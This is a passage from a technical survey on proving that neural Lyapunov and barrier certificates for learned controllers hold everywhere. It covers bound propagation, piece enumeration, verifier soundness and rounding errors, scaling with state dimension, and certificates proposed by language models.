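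Run-time assurance for learned controllers has since moved closer to flight. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used drones in place of spacecraft. The drones had neural network controllers and a filter that enforced limits on position and speed. Machine-learning agents have also flown the X-62. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In a later programme on the same aircraft, engineers evaluated safety rules meant to keep an autonomous agent within limits set by its operators, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

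## Proving that a certificate holds at every state

Training makes a Lyapunov or barrier condition hold at the states the program samples. A verifier has to prove, with a finite amount of computation, that the condition also holds at the infinitely many other states.

### Why a million samples are not a proof

Take the closed loop x' = 0.5x and V = x² again. One step changes V by

D(x) = (0.5x)² − x²,

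and the Lyapunov condition requires D to be negative. Suppose a program tests a million evenly spaced states between 1 and 2 and finds D negative at all of them. The test states are a millionth apart, so the result leaves open what happens between them.

A neural network can have a flaw in such a gap. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Three of these units can add a spike to V that is centered at the state 0.75000025, is 5 high and extends one ten-millionth to either side. From x = 1.5000005 the system moves to the peak of the spike, so V rises from 2.25 to about 5.56. The evenly spaced tests all miss this rise, and a set of a million random tests would miss it about three times in four.

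Trained networks rarely contain such a needle, but small violations do survive training. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports three counterexamples to a candidate V with four state variables, whose 50 units divide the region into 14,474 pieces. Training on counterexamples may make the remaining violations harder to find, because it tends to remove the large ones first.

If a million random samples contain no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the condition fails on less than about three millionths of the region. But the Lyapunov argument works only if that fraction is zero, because a trajectory that reaches a state where the condition fails may leave the certified region from there.

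Samples can prove the condition across an interval when they come with a guaranteed limit on how fast D can change. Between 1 and 2, the slope of D is never steeper than 3. At x = 1.5, D is −1.6875, and every state in the interval is within 0.5 of that point. D therefore cannot exceed −1.6875 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.1875, so this one sample and the slope limit prove the condition for the whole interval. Computing the limit is the hard part for a neural network.

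### Splitting a region into cells

Verifiers usually compute bounds for one cell of the region at a time. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. If x lies between 1 and 2, the next state lies between 0.5 and 1, so V is at most 1 after the step. V is at least 1 before the step, so the change is at most 1 − 1 = 0. This bound is inconclusive because the condition requires a negative change.

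The true maximum is −0.75, at x = 1. The bound is loose because it combines the largest V after the step, which requires x = 2, with the smallest V before it, which requires x = 1. Splitting the cell at 1.5 reduces this mismatch enough to prove the condition on both halves.

| Cell | Largest V after the step | Smallest V before it | Bound on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5625 | 1 | −0.4375 |
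| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |

Splitting never works for a cell that touches the target. If x lies between 0 and b, V is at most 0.25b² after the step and at least 0 before it, so the upper bound on D is 0.25b², which is positive for every b. Halving the cell always leaves one half that touches 0. A sharper bound would not help either, because D is 0 at the target and the condition requires D to be negative.

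This is why many of the proofs in earlier sections leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. In the example, the neighbourhood can be tiny. A cell from a to b passes whenever b is less than 2a, so four cells cover the states from 0.1 to 1, and 20 cover those from a millionth to 1. Rounding errors limit how small the neighbourhood can be, since V changes by less than a trillionth at x = 0.000001.

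### The main kinds of verifier

Satisfiability solvers look for a counterexample. The user asks whether any x between 1 and 2 has D(x) ≥ 0, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that none does. When the conditions contain only polynomials, a solver such as Z3 can either prove that no counterexample exists or find a real one, as Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. For sines and exponentials, researchers use dReal, whose proofs are reliable but whose counterexamples may be false. These solvers reason about the whole network and the dynamics together, so they slow down quickly as networks grow.

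Mixed-integer programming turns the question into an optimisation problem: find the state where D is largest. If the maximum is below zero, the condition holds. The program describes each ReLU unit exactly, using a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Fifty such units have about a quadrillion on-off combinations. A good solver can usually rule out most of them in large groups, but this isn't guaranteed. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear or have piecewise linear bounds.

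Bound propagation carries guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer. Plain intervals lose track of the fact that two quantities depend on the same x, but linear bounds preserve some of this information. Between 1 and 2, the curve x² lies above the line 3x − 2.25 and below the line 3x − 2. It follows that

D(x) ≤ 0.25(3x − 2) − (3x − 2.25) = 1.75 − 2.25x ≤ −0.5,

which proves the cell from 1 to 2 without a split. ReLU units get similar lines. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75(z + 1) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

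The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts slopes like this α to tighten the final bound. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits the cell, or splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases, and the β terms account for the splits in the bounds. A graphics processor can handle many cells at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool placed first among 13 in that year's edition of the field's annual contest. One of the contest's benchmarks involves verifying Lyapunov conditions for a planar quadrotor. Its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network, so the tools did not have to handle sines and cosines.

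The last method enumerates the pieces of a ReLU network. The network is linear on each piece, and its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, so the only difficulty left within a piece is the dynamics. For example, two ReLU units can produce V(x) = |x|. Suppose the system is dx/dt = −x + x³. To the right of zero, V has slope 1, so dV/dt = −x + x³, which is negative for x between 0 and 1. To the left, V has slope −1, so dV/dt = x − x³, which is negative for x between −1 and 0.

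Ren and colleagues use this method for barrier functions. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when h does not fall at the set's edge, on each piece that the edge crosses. Their program therefore checks only those pieces, following the edge from one to the next. They applied it to 24 barrier functions for systems with two to six state variables. It proved 17 of them and refuted the other seven, although researchers had trained all 24 to serve as certificates. Run times ranged from four seconds to more than eight hours.

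### Bounding the slope of a barrier network

In continuous time, the barrier condition contains the slopes of h along each state variable, written ∇h. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, every state with h ≥ 0 needs a permitted action u for which

∇h·f + ∇h·g u + αh ≥ 0,

where α is now a positive constant. Ordinary bound propagation limits the network's output but not its slopes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended it to cover both.

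By the chain rule, the slope of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix contains the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its units. Vertovec and colleagues use tanh units, whose slope at input y is 1 − tanh²(y), and enclose this curve between two straight lines.

Next they need a bound on the product of two uncertain quantities, p and q. Since neither can be below its minimum, (p − p_min)(q − q_min) ≥ 0, and therefore

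pq ≥ p_min q + q_min p − p_min q_min.

This is a McCormick relaxation. For p between 1 and 2 and q between 3 and 5, it gives pq ≥ q + 3p − 3. At p = 1.5 and q = 4, the bound is 5.5 and the product is 6. Using the maxima of p and q instead of the minima gives another valid lower bound, and Vertovec and colleagues average the two. They start with the last layer and multiply in one earlier layer at a time, which yields linear bounds on ∇h.

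They also replace f and g with linear approximations that have guaranteed error bounds, and apply the McCormick relaxation again to multiply them by ∇h. The result is a linear function of the state that never exceeds the left side of the barrier condition. Each cell is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so the linear function is lowest at a corner, and the program only has to check the corners. If this lower bound is inconclusive, the program computes an upper bound to see whether the condition definitely fails in the cell. If that is inconclusive too, it splits the cell across its longest edge and tries again.

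Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six systems and proved the condition over the whole state space for each. Four have no actions, so f alone determines their motion. Three of these have two state variables, and the fourth, an aerial vehicle avoiding an obstacle, has three. The other two have actions, which the dReal-based method did not handle.

| System | Units in the hidden layers of h | Cells examined | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
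|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without actions | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Without actions | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Without actions | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Without actions | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| Planar system with two actions | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-pole (four state variables) | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

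In the two cases that dReal finished, the new method was 383 and 312 times faster, on a machine with an old consumer graphics card. The total time depended on both the time per cell and the number of cells. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per cell, compared with about one millisecond for networks with two layers of 64 units. The cart-pole's cells were among the fastest to check, but there were three million of them, mainly because the system has more state variables. The tests don't show how the method compares with verifiers for ReLU networks, since all six networks used tanh.

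The proofs also apply only inside the box where Vertovec and colleagues checked the condition. In the planar system, the second state variable changes at the rate −x₂² + u₂, and the action u₂ is at most 0.5. Once x₂ is below about −0.71, it keeps falling whatever the policy does, and the system leaves the box at x₂ = −2. The conditions they check do not require h to be negative there. If it is not, the set where h ≥ 0 is not invariant inside the box.

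### Hyperlyve: checking a network piece by piece

Wayment and colleagues' tool Hyperlyve enumerates the pieces of a Lyapunov function with one hidden layer. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in November, extended the tool to deeper networks and built it into a training loop. Starting from one piece, the program finds its boundaries and crosses each in turn. Each crossing switches a unit on or off and leads to a neighboring piece. Each piece of one layer contains its own separate set of pieces from the next layer, so many processor cores can work in parallel without coordinating.

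The program can then check that V is positive by evaluating it only at the corners of each piece, because a linear function on a piece with flat walls has its minimum at a corner. To check the decrease condition, the program needs bounds only for the dynamics, because ∇V is constant on each piece. It computes these bounds by linear bound propagation and splits the piece where necessary. This simpler calculation lets Yarbrough and colleagues exclude only the states within 0.000001 of the target. They put the excluded radius at about 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 for three competing tools.

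On a network with eight inputs, the program listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while two other enumeration tools had not finished after an hour. It was slightly slower than one or both of them on three small networks. Yarbrough and colleagues then compared it with α,β-CROWN and with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, on Lyapunov functions that were already valid:

| System (state variables) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
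|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural policy (2) | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system (3) | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Robot arm with a neural policy (4) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143 s |
| Epidemic model (5) | 140 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model (7 to 10) | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 s |

A violation can be hard to find. Near the end of training for the robot arm, one candidate V failed on a single piece. Hyperlyve found the failure in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time.

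The arm is stronger evidence than the epidemic model, even though the epidemic model has up to ten variables. Those variables are infection levels, which are never negative, so if small outbreaks die out exponentially, a suitably weighted sum of them is a linear Lyapunov function. The trained networks for this model had fewer than 300 pieces.

Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve certifies stability throughout the given region, where some rival tools certify only a smaller region of attraction. This claims too much, because V can fall everywhere in a box that trajectories leave. One of their test systems is

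dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

in a box from −10 to 10 in each variable. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. This system does settle from every start, but a check inside the box cannot prove it. The proof covers only the largest level set of V that fits inside the box, as with the other methods.

### What the complexity result implies

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this type is co-NP-complete, for both the positivity condition and the decrease condition. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a certificate fails somewhere is in NP, because one bad state is enough evidence. Deciding whether it holds everywhere is the opposite problem, which puts it in co-NP. "Complete" means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in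 co-NP.

No verifier can be fast on every certificate unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Unless NP = co-NP, some valid certificates also have no short proof that others could use to check a verifier's work.

The result concerns the worst case as networks and systems grow, so it does not rule out verifying any particular certificate. Yarbrough and colleagues note that their program does much better on average than the worst case suggests. Under assumptions about random weights, the expected number of pieces grows as a power of the number of units, with the number of state variables as the exponent. For a fixed system, a wider network then takes more computation to verify, but not exponentially more. Engineers can also make verification easier by training for few pieces and wide margins, or by using a quadratic V where one exists.

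The result for the decrease condition is stated more generally than its proof supports. The proof assumes that, for any smooth dynamics, a computer can quickly confirm that a given state violates the condition. This is reasonable for quadratic equations, but with sines and exponentials it may be impossible to decide whether a value is exactly zero. Yarbrough and colleagues say this part of their program has no guaranteed finishing time. The problem may therefore be harder than co-NP for some systems, but the practical lesson is the same.

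### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and a bug in it can make a false certificate look proved. Anyone can check a counterexample by evaluating the network and the dynamics at the reported state, but there is no similarly quick way to check that no counterexample exists.

Wayment and colleagues described the first version of Hyperlyve as sound and complete, meaning that its "valid" and "invalid" verdicts are both correct. But to find the largest dV/dt on each piece, it used an optimiser that samples the piece and is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Its verdict that an 80-unit candidate with 876,655 pieces was valid therefore rested on sampling. Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and replaced the optimiser with guaranteed bounds. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 contest, also infers from samples that a property holds,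 and its developer calls these answers unsound.

Other errors arise where the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly. A ReLU unit has no defined slope at the point where it switches on. Ren and colleagues point out that several barrier verifiers assign a slope there anyway, which is not rigorous. Yarbrough and colleagues report that a competing enumeration tool, RPM, returns incorrect results for Lyapunov networks, in which many boundaries between linear regions meet at the target.

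Rounding can make a verifier's conclusion false on a real computer even when its reasoning is correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the network as a mathematical function from the network as a computer runs it. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In single precision, a common number format, it is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. Let s be the result of this calculation, and let the policy for x' = 2x + u be u = −1.5sx, where x is the error. A proof in exact arithmetic correctly concludes that the error halves at each step, but in single precision s is 0, so u is 0 and the error doubles.

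Szász and colleagues built image classifiers whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the computer's operations, and these classifiers fooled every verifier the team tested. An attacker would have to plant such a mechanism deliberately. In an ordinary network, the discrepancies caused by precision and order are usually small, and a condition proved with a margin, such as −0.4375, can still hold despite them. Margins are smallest near the target and at the edge of a safe set.

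Rounding also makes it difficult to judge verifiers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance. One tool could then prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample that relies on the tolerance no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Outside checks are becoming more necessary because developers now build verifiers with AI. Vibecheck's team, for example, made it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

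*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) directly measures the error rates of general software verifiers applied to the program code of neural networks, using 912 test problems with known answers. The verifiers reached no conclusion on most problems, and 3 per cent of all verdicts were wrong. One tool, PeSCo, gave a wrong "safe" verdict about 17 per cent of the time. These figures do not apply to specialised tools such as α,β-CROWN, but they show that a program designed to produce proofs can regularly produce false ones.

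Proving that a verifier has no bugs would remove the problem, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. In the example, the proof is a list of two cells, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2, with the bounds −7/16 and −5/4. However the verifier chose the cells, the checker only has to confirm that they cover the interval and recompute the bounds in exact fractions.

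The verifier Marabou already writes such proofs. Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), but researchers have built another in the language Imandra and proved it correct. Few other verifiers can write proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) counts only a handful of attempts and describes the resulting proofs as extremely large, which increases the verifier's memory use and harms the checker's performance. A written proof for Vertovec and colleagues' cart-pole would list at least 1.5 million cells, each with bounds on both the dynamics and the network.

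*TorchLean* (2026) brings bound propagation into Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. It states explicitly where a proof relies on the computer's own arithmetic. Its developers are still working on reproducing α,β-CROWN's full search. Engineers who want a theorem about a whole machine often accept an outside verifier's result about the network without rechecking it in the theorem prover. In the Imandra version of the method in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), for example, these results enter the larger proof as axioms. The theorem prover then checks everything except the claim about the network, so an undetected bug in the verifier could make the final theorem false.

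## How proofs scale with the number of state variables

A drone that flies in three dimensions has twelve state variables, three each for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Most of the proofs described so far concern systems with two to six. Extending a proof from six variables to twelve is far harder than extending it from three to six, and a faster computer helps little.

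### Three kinds of scale

Proofs get harder with larger networks, more state variables, or more complicated dynamics. A new method may improve on only one of these, so a record for one kind of scale is little evidence of progress on the others.

Network size often has the mildest effect. The largest barrier network that Vertovec and colleagues verified had 16 times as many connections between its hidden layers as their smaller ones, and each cell took about 16 times as long to verify. Small cells also simplify the network in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's verifier, which needs an on-off variable only for units that can switch within the cell. Size can matter more for methods that list a network's linear pieces. In Yarbrough and colleagues' tests, a policy with eight inputs and two layers of 64 units had 734 pieces, while another with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.4 million.

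Complicated dynamics can affect proof time more than the number of variables does. Yarbrough and colleagues needed 77 seconds to certify an epidemic model with ten state variables and 3,194 seconds for a two-link robot arm with four. The arm's equations contain sines, cosines and a matrix inverse, and its policy has four layers of 64 units. The number of pieces in the Lyapunov function does not explain the difference. The arm's function had 3,010 pieces, while the Lorenz system, whose equations contain only sums and products, took 43 seconds with 10,868.

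Proofs over a limited time show the same pattern. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools that follow a set of starting states forwards for a fixed number of steps, checking that every trajectory reaches a goal and avoids danger on the way. The paper's own tool, CLIPPER, took half a second on a problem with six state variables, but none of the six could prove that a spacecraft with four would dock safely.

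### Counting cells

Verification time grows most steeply with the number of state variables. If a verifier divides each variable's range into ten parts, it must check 10ⁿ cells for n variables. The table gives the time at one millisecond per cell, roughly the speed of Vertovec and colleagues' program on its smaller networks.

| State variables | Cells | Time at 1 ms per cell | Cells that touch the edge of the box |
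|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds | 36% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 59% |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 74% |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 93% |

With ten divisions per variable, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more variables in the same time. Ten divisions may also be too few. Vertovec and colleagues' program examined three million cells for the cart-pole, or about 42 divisions of each of its four variables. Twelve variables divided that finely would give about 3 × 10¹⁹ cells, and examining them at one millisecond each would take nearly a billion years.

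Good verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting cells only where a bound is inconclusive. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cells at once, and so discards large regions early. For x' = 0.5x, 20 cells split adaptively covered the states from a millionth to 1, while equal cells narrow enough for the smallest states would number about a million.

Adaptive splitting stops helping when the condition holds by only a small margin over much of the region. Lyapunov conditions tend to have little margin at the edge of the certified region, and Li and colleagues found that small violations could remain there even after training on counterexamples. Large cells in the middle of the box save a lot of work with two variables, but with twelve, 93 per cent of equal-sized cells touch the edge. If those cells must be small in every direction, using large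 cells in the middle saves almost nothing.

Each split also halves the range of only one variable. If a bound is loose because all twelve variables interact, the verifier may have to halve all of their ranges before the bound is tight enough, which turns one cell into 4,096. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster verifier of this kind for graphics processors, but still describes the growth with state dimension as an open problem that can make verification intractable.

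### The largest proofs so far

Tools that follow a set of states forwards do not have to divide up the whole state space, but they face a related problem. CLIPPER encloses the possible states at each step in a box, and a box fits badly when the set rotates. Take the system

x' = 0.6x − 0.6y, y' = 0.6x + 0.6y.

Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and moves it 15 per cent closer to the target. But the smallest upright box around the rotated set is 20 per cent wider than the box before it. After ten steps the box is six times its original width, although every real trajectory has covered four-fifths of the distance to the target. Splitting the starting set reduces the error, but the computation required again grows with the number of variables.

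The next table collects results from 2025 and 2026, including two for much larger systems. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) relies on a special property of the dynamics, while *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical estimate. Network sizes appear as layers × units.

| System | State variables | Networks | Property | Evidence | Source |
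|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | policy 2 × 6, V 2 × 8 | stability | proof | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Robot arm | 4 | policy 4 × 64, V 3 × 14 | stability | proof | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Cart-pole | 4 | barrier 2 × 64, no policy | a safe action always exists | proof | Vertovec and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | policy up to 4 × 8, neural V | stability | proof | Long and colleagues |
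| Planar quadrotor, larger region | 6 | neural policy and V | stability | search for counterexamples | Li and colleagues |
| Attitude control | 6 | neural policy | goal and safety within 30 steps | proof | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Epidemic model | 10 | V 3 × 8, no policy | stability | proof | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | neural policy and V | stability | simulation | Li and colleagues |
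| Quadrotor in 3D | 12 | neural policy | goal and safety within 50 steps | none: no tool succeeded | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Linear system | 500 | none | stability | statistical estimate | Zanotta and colleagues |
| Coupled oscillators | 9,000 | neural policy and barrier | safety | proof that requires order-preserving dynamics | Alavi and colleagues |

Among nonlinear systems without special structure, the planar quadrotor of Long and colleagues, with six state variables, appears to be the largest with a neural policy and a full proof of stability. Li and colleagues could not prove stability for the same kind of machine, partly because they tried to certify a region about six times as wide in each direction, which in six dimensions means nearly 60,000 times the volume. They also worked in continuous time, where the verifier must multiply the slopes of V by the dynamics. They name the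 loose bounds on these products as the main obstacle to larger systems.

In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, six state variables is also the most for which any tool completed a proof over a limited number of steps. CLIPPER enclosed the behaviour of a 12-variable aircraft for 20 steps, but the aircraft does not meet its specification, so no tool could have proved that it does. The comparison covers only systems that move in discrete steps, and Akinwande and colleagues caution that the performance results do not automatically carry over to continuous time.

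### Systems that preserve order

Alavi and colleagues' oscillators escape the cell count because their dynamics are monotone. Write x ≤ y if no variable is larger in state x than in state y. A system is monotone if

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where f gives the next state and u and v are inputs, either control actions or disturbances. Road traffic can behave this way: more cars on every stretch now never lead to fewer cars on any stretch a moment later.

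This makes it possible to prove safety by checking a few extreme states. Suppose the highest state in a region, under the largest disturbance, moves to a state that is no higher in any variable. Then no state that starts below it can ever rise above it. A single evaluation of f proves this, whether there are two variables or 10,000.

Alavi and colleagues generalise the idea with a neural barrier that is itself monotone, so their program only has to check the lowest and highest corners of each cell. They certified a 1,000-variable traffic model in nine minutes and a network of 13,659 oscillators in 13 minutes. They also trained a policy for the 9,000 oscillators in under seven minutes, using 9,007 calls to a simulator.

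For these systems, the method removes the exponential growth in computation as long as a few cells are enough. The theorem on the number of simulator calls assumes that the number of cells does not grow with the number of variables. It also requires the set of unsafe states to be "upper-closed", meaning that any state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe. A limit on traffic density meets this requirement, but a pole that can fall to either side does not. A swinging pendulum is not even monotone, because if two pendulums are released on the right, the one that starts further right is further left half a swing later.

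Monotonicity also makes the policy's task easy. Lower actions never lead to higher states, so if any policy can keep the system below its limits, always applying the lowest permitted action can too. The 9,000-variable proof is therefore weak evidence about policies that have to balance a machine.

Alavi and colleagues argue that their assumption loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding tracks a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and these limits form a box. For the rotating system above, the box grows by 20 per cent per step, and the proof fails even though the system is stable.

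### Statistical certificates

Zanotta and colleagues' method, SCORE, estimates the highest value of dV/dt in a region. If that maximum is below zero, V falls everywhere in the region. SCORE runs many simulated searches that climb towards high values of dV/dt, adding random noise so that they don't all settle on the nearest peak. It then divides the results into blocks and keeps the highest value from each.

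It then fits these values with a distribution from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a much shorter record. The fitted distribution has a ceiling at

z* = μ − σ/ξ,

where μ describes the location of the values, σ their spread and ξ, which must be negative, the shape of the upper tail. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an upper confidence limit for the ceiling. SCORE accepts the region if this limit is below zero and the data pass a goodness-of-fit test.

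Zanotta and colleagues call the result a "conditional statistical certificate", with a nominal confidence level of 99.99 per cent for the 500-variable system. This figure holds only if the searches ran long enough to sample the region in the right proportions, the blocks were large enough, and the highest peak has a regular shape. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of searches generally cannot confirm the first condition. If every search missed a narrow spike where V rises, the data would look the same as if the spike did not exist, and the program would still report 99.99 per cent.

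The number of state variables also affects the estimated maximum. By their theorem, ξ is −p/N, where N is the number of variables and p is 2 for an ordinary rounded peak. With 500 variables and such a peak, ξ is −0.004 and the ceiling lies 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.008, the ceiling would be 125σ above μ. A tiny error in ξ can therefore shift the estimated maximum far relative to the spread of the data.

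The 500-variable test provides little evidence about nonlinear machines, because the system was linear, dx/dt = Mx, and had no policy. For such a system, solving one standard matrix equation gives an exact quadratic Lyapunov function, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for 500 variables. Zanotta and colleagues report that four other methods reached only 2 to 20 variables within ten minutes, but none of those methods is the natural choice for a linear system.

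SCORE's only nonlinear test had two variables. With the same Lyapunov function V, SCORE accepted 83 per cent of the true region of attraction, while an exact method proved 95 per cent. SCORE avoids the exponential growth in computation by giving up the proof, and nobody has yet shown how reliable its results are for a large nonlinear system with a learned policy.

### Proving the parts separately

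Mandal and colleagues' chain of certificates for a docking spacecraft divides the journey into stages, each of which still involves every state variable. A group of robots or vehicles also offers a way to divide the variables. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* gives each agent i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which depends only on that agent's state, and requires

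dVᵢ/dt ≤ λᵢᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ,

where the sum covers the agent's current neighbours. An agent interacts with at most a fixed number of neighbours, all within a limited distance. The numbers λ form a matrix that must meet two conditions. The entries that link different agents must not be negative (a Metzler matrix), and all eigenvalues must have negative real parts (a Hurwitz matrix). The second condition means that each agent's own convergence outweighs the disturbance it receives from the others.

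For example, take two robots with

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding the inequalities shows that V₁ + V₂ falls at a rate of at least its own value per second, so both robots reach their goals. The inequalities also allow V₁ to rise for a while if V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 10, so the first robot can move away from its goal to let the second one pass. If the coupling were 3 instead of 1, the matrix would have a positive eigenvalue and the inequalities would allow both functions to grow.

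Safety works similarly. Each agent has a barrier function that depends on its own state and its neighbours', and the corresponding matrix must be Metzler. This means that when an agent is at the edge of its safe set and its neighbours are safe, the neighbours' terms can only strengthen the requirement to stay inside.

Local checks can involve far fewer cells than a check of the whole group. Ten vehicles with two state variables each have 20 variables in total, which gives 10²⁰ cells at ten divisions per variable. If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead and the one behind, a local check involves six variables and a million cells. Ten such checks involve ten million cells, and identical vehicles can share one check. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables in each neighbourhood, and robots with four variables and two neighbours each need checks with twelve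 variables.

The method can also transfer policies and certificates from a small system to a larger one with the same local structure. The matrix condition still has to hold for the larger system, and the guarantee may weaken as the system grows. For a line of robots whose matrix has −2 on the diagonal and 1 for each direct neighbour, the guaranteed rate of convergence is 1 per second for two robots, 0.08 for ten and 0.001 for a hundred. If the neighbour entries are 0.5 instead, the rate stays above 1 for a line of any length. Decomposition therefore helps much more with large groups of simple, weakly coupled machines than with a single machine whose variables all affect one another strongly.

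### Certificates proposed by language models

People with experience can often guess the form of a certificate from a similar problem. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models can do the same. It contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of these systems also need a controller.

One AI agent retrieves a similar problem that the framework has already solved. A second proposes a formula for the barrier and, where necessary, the controller. A third tests the proposal at 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, sends it to a solver such as Z3. When a proposal fails, the second agent receives the violated condition and any counterexample and tries again. It gets up to five main attempts, each with up to four refinements.

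With Claude Sonnet 4, the framework solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, the framework solved 46, compared with 17. Most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback, because Claude's first proposals in the framework solved 49 problems, eight more than the single prompt, and later attempts solved another 41.

Many of these problems may be easy. In one of Taheri and colleagues' examples, the system shrinks its state a hundredfold at every step. In another, each of the four state variables has its own actuator, and the actuators have no limits. The barriers in all three published examples are quadratic, and the controller in the third is a short formula. The results therefore do not show that a language model can find a certificate for a neural policy. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably solve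 more.

A solver's proof is equally valid whether a person or a language model wrote the certificate. However, the framework sometimes replaces functions such as sines with Taylor approximations before the check, and the proof then applies only to the approximate system unless it includes a bound on the error.

The time needed to check a certificate still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, even when a better method proposes the certificate. Taheri and colleagues report that their solvers frequently timed out as the dimension and complexity of the dynamics increased. The unsolved problems included systems that combine trigonometric and exponential terms. A language model can shorten the check only if it finds a certificate that is easier to verify, such as a simple polynomial or one that splits into weakly coupled parts.

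## From a proof about a model to a physical machine

A verifier proves a result about a set of equations, but the real machine may follow different ones. The policy u = −1.5x provably halves the error at each step if the machine follows the model x' = 2x + u. If the real factor is 2.6 instead of 2, the error grows by 10 per cent at each step, and an error of 0.1 exceeds 1 after 25 steps.

The policy tolerates some inaccuracy in the model, since it stabilises any system x' = ax + u with a between 0.5 and 2.5. The proof used only a = 2, so it doesn't show where that tolerance ends. The mismatch would show up in operation, because V = x² would rise by 21 per cent at each step instead of falling to a quarter of its previous value, but by then the machine would already be moving away from its target.

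### Wrong parameters and outside disturbances

A robust certificate requires V to fall for every system the engineer considers possible. If the factor a lies within δ of 2, the policy u = −1.5x leaves an error of at most (0.5 + δ)|x|, so V = x² is valid for every δ below 0.5. The same proof therefore covers a = 2.4 but not a = 2.6.

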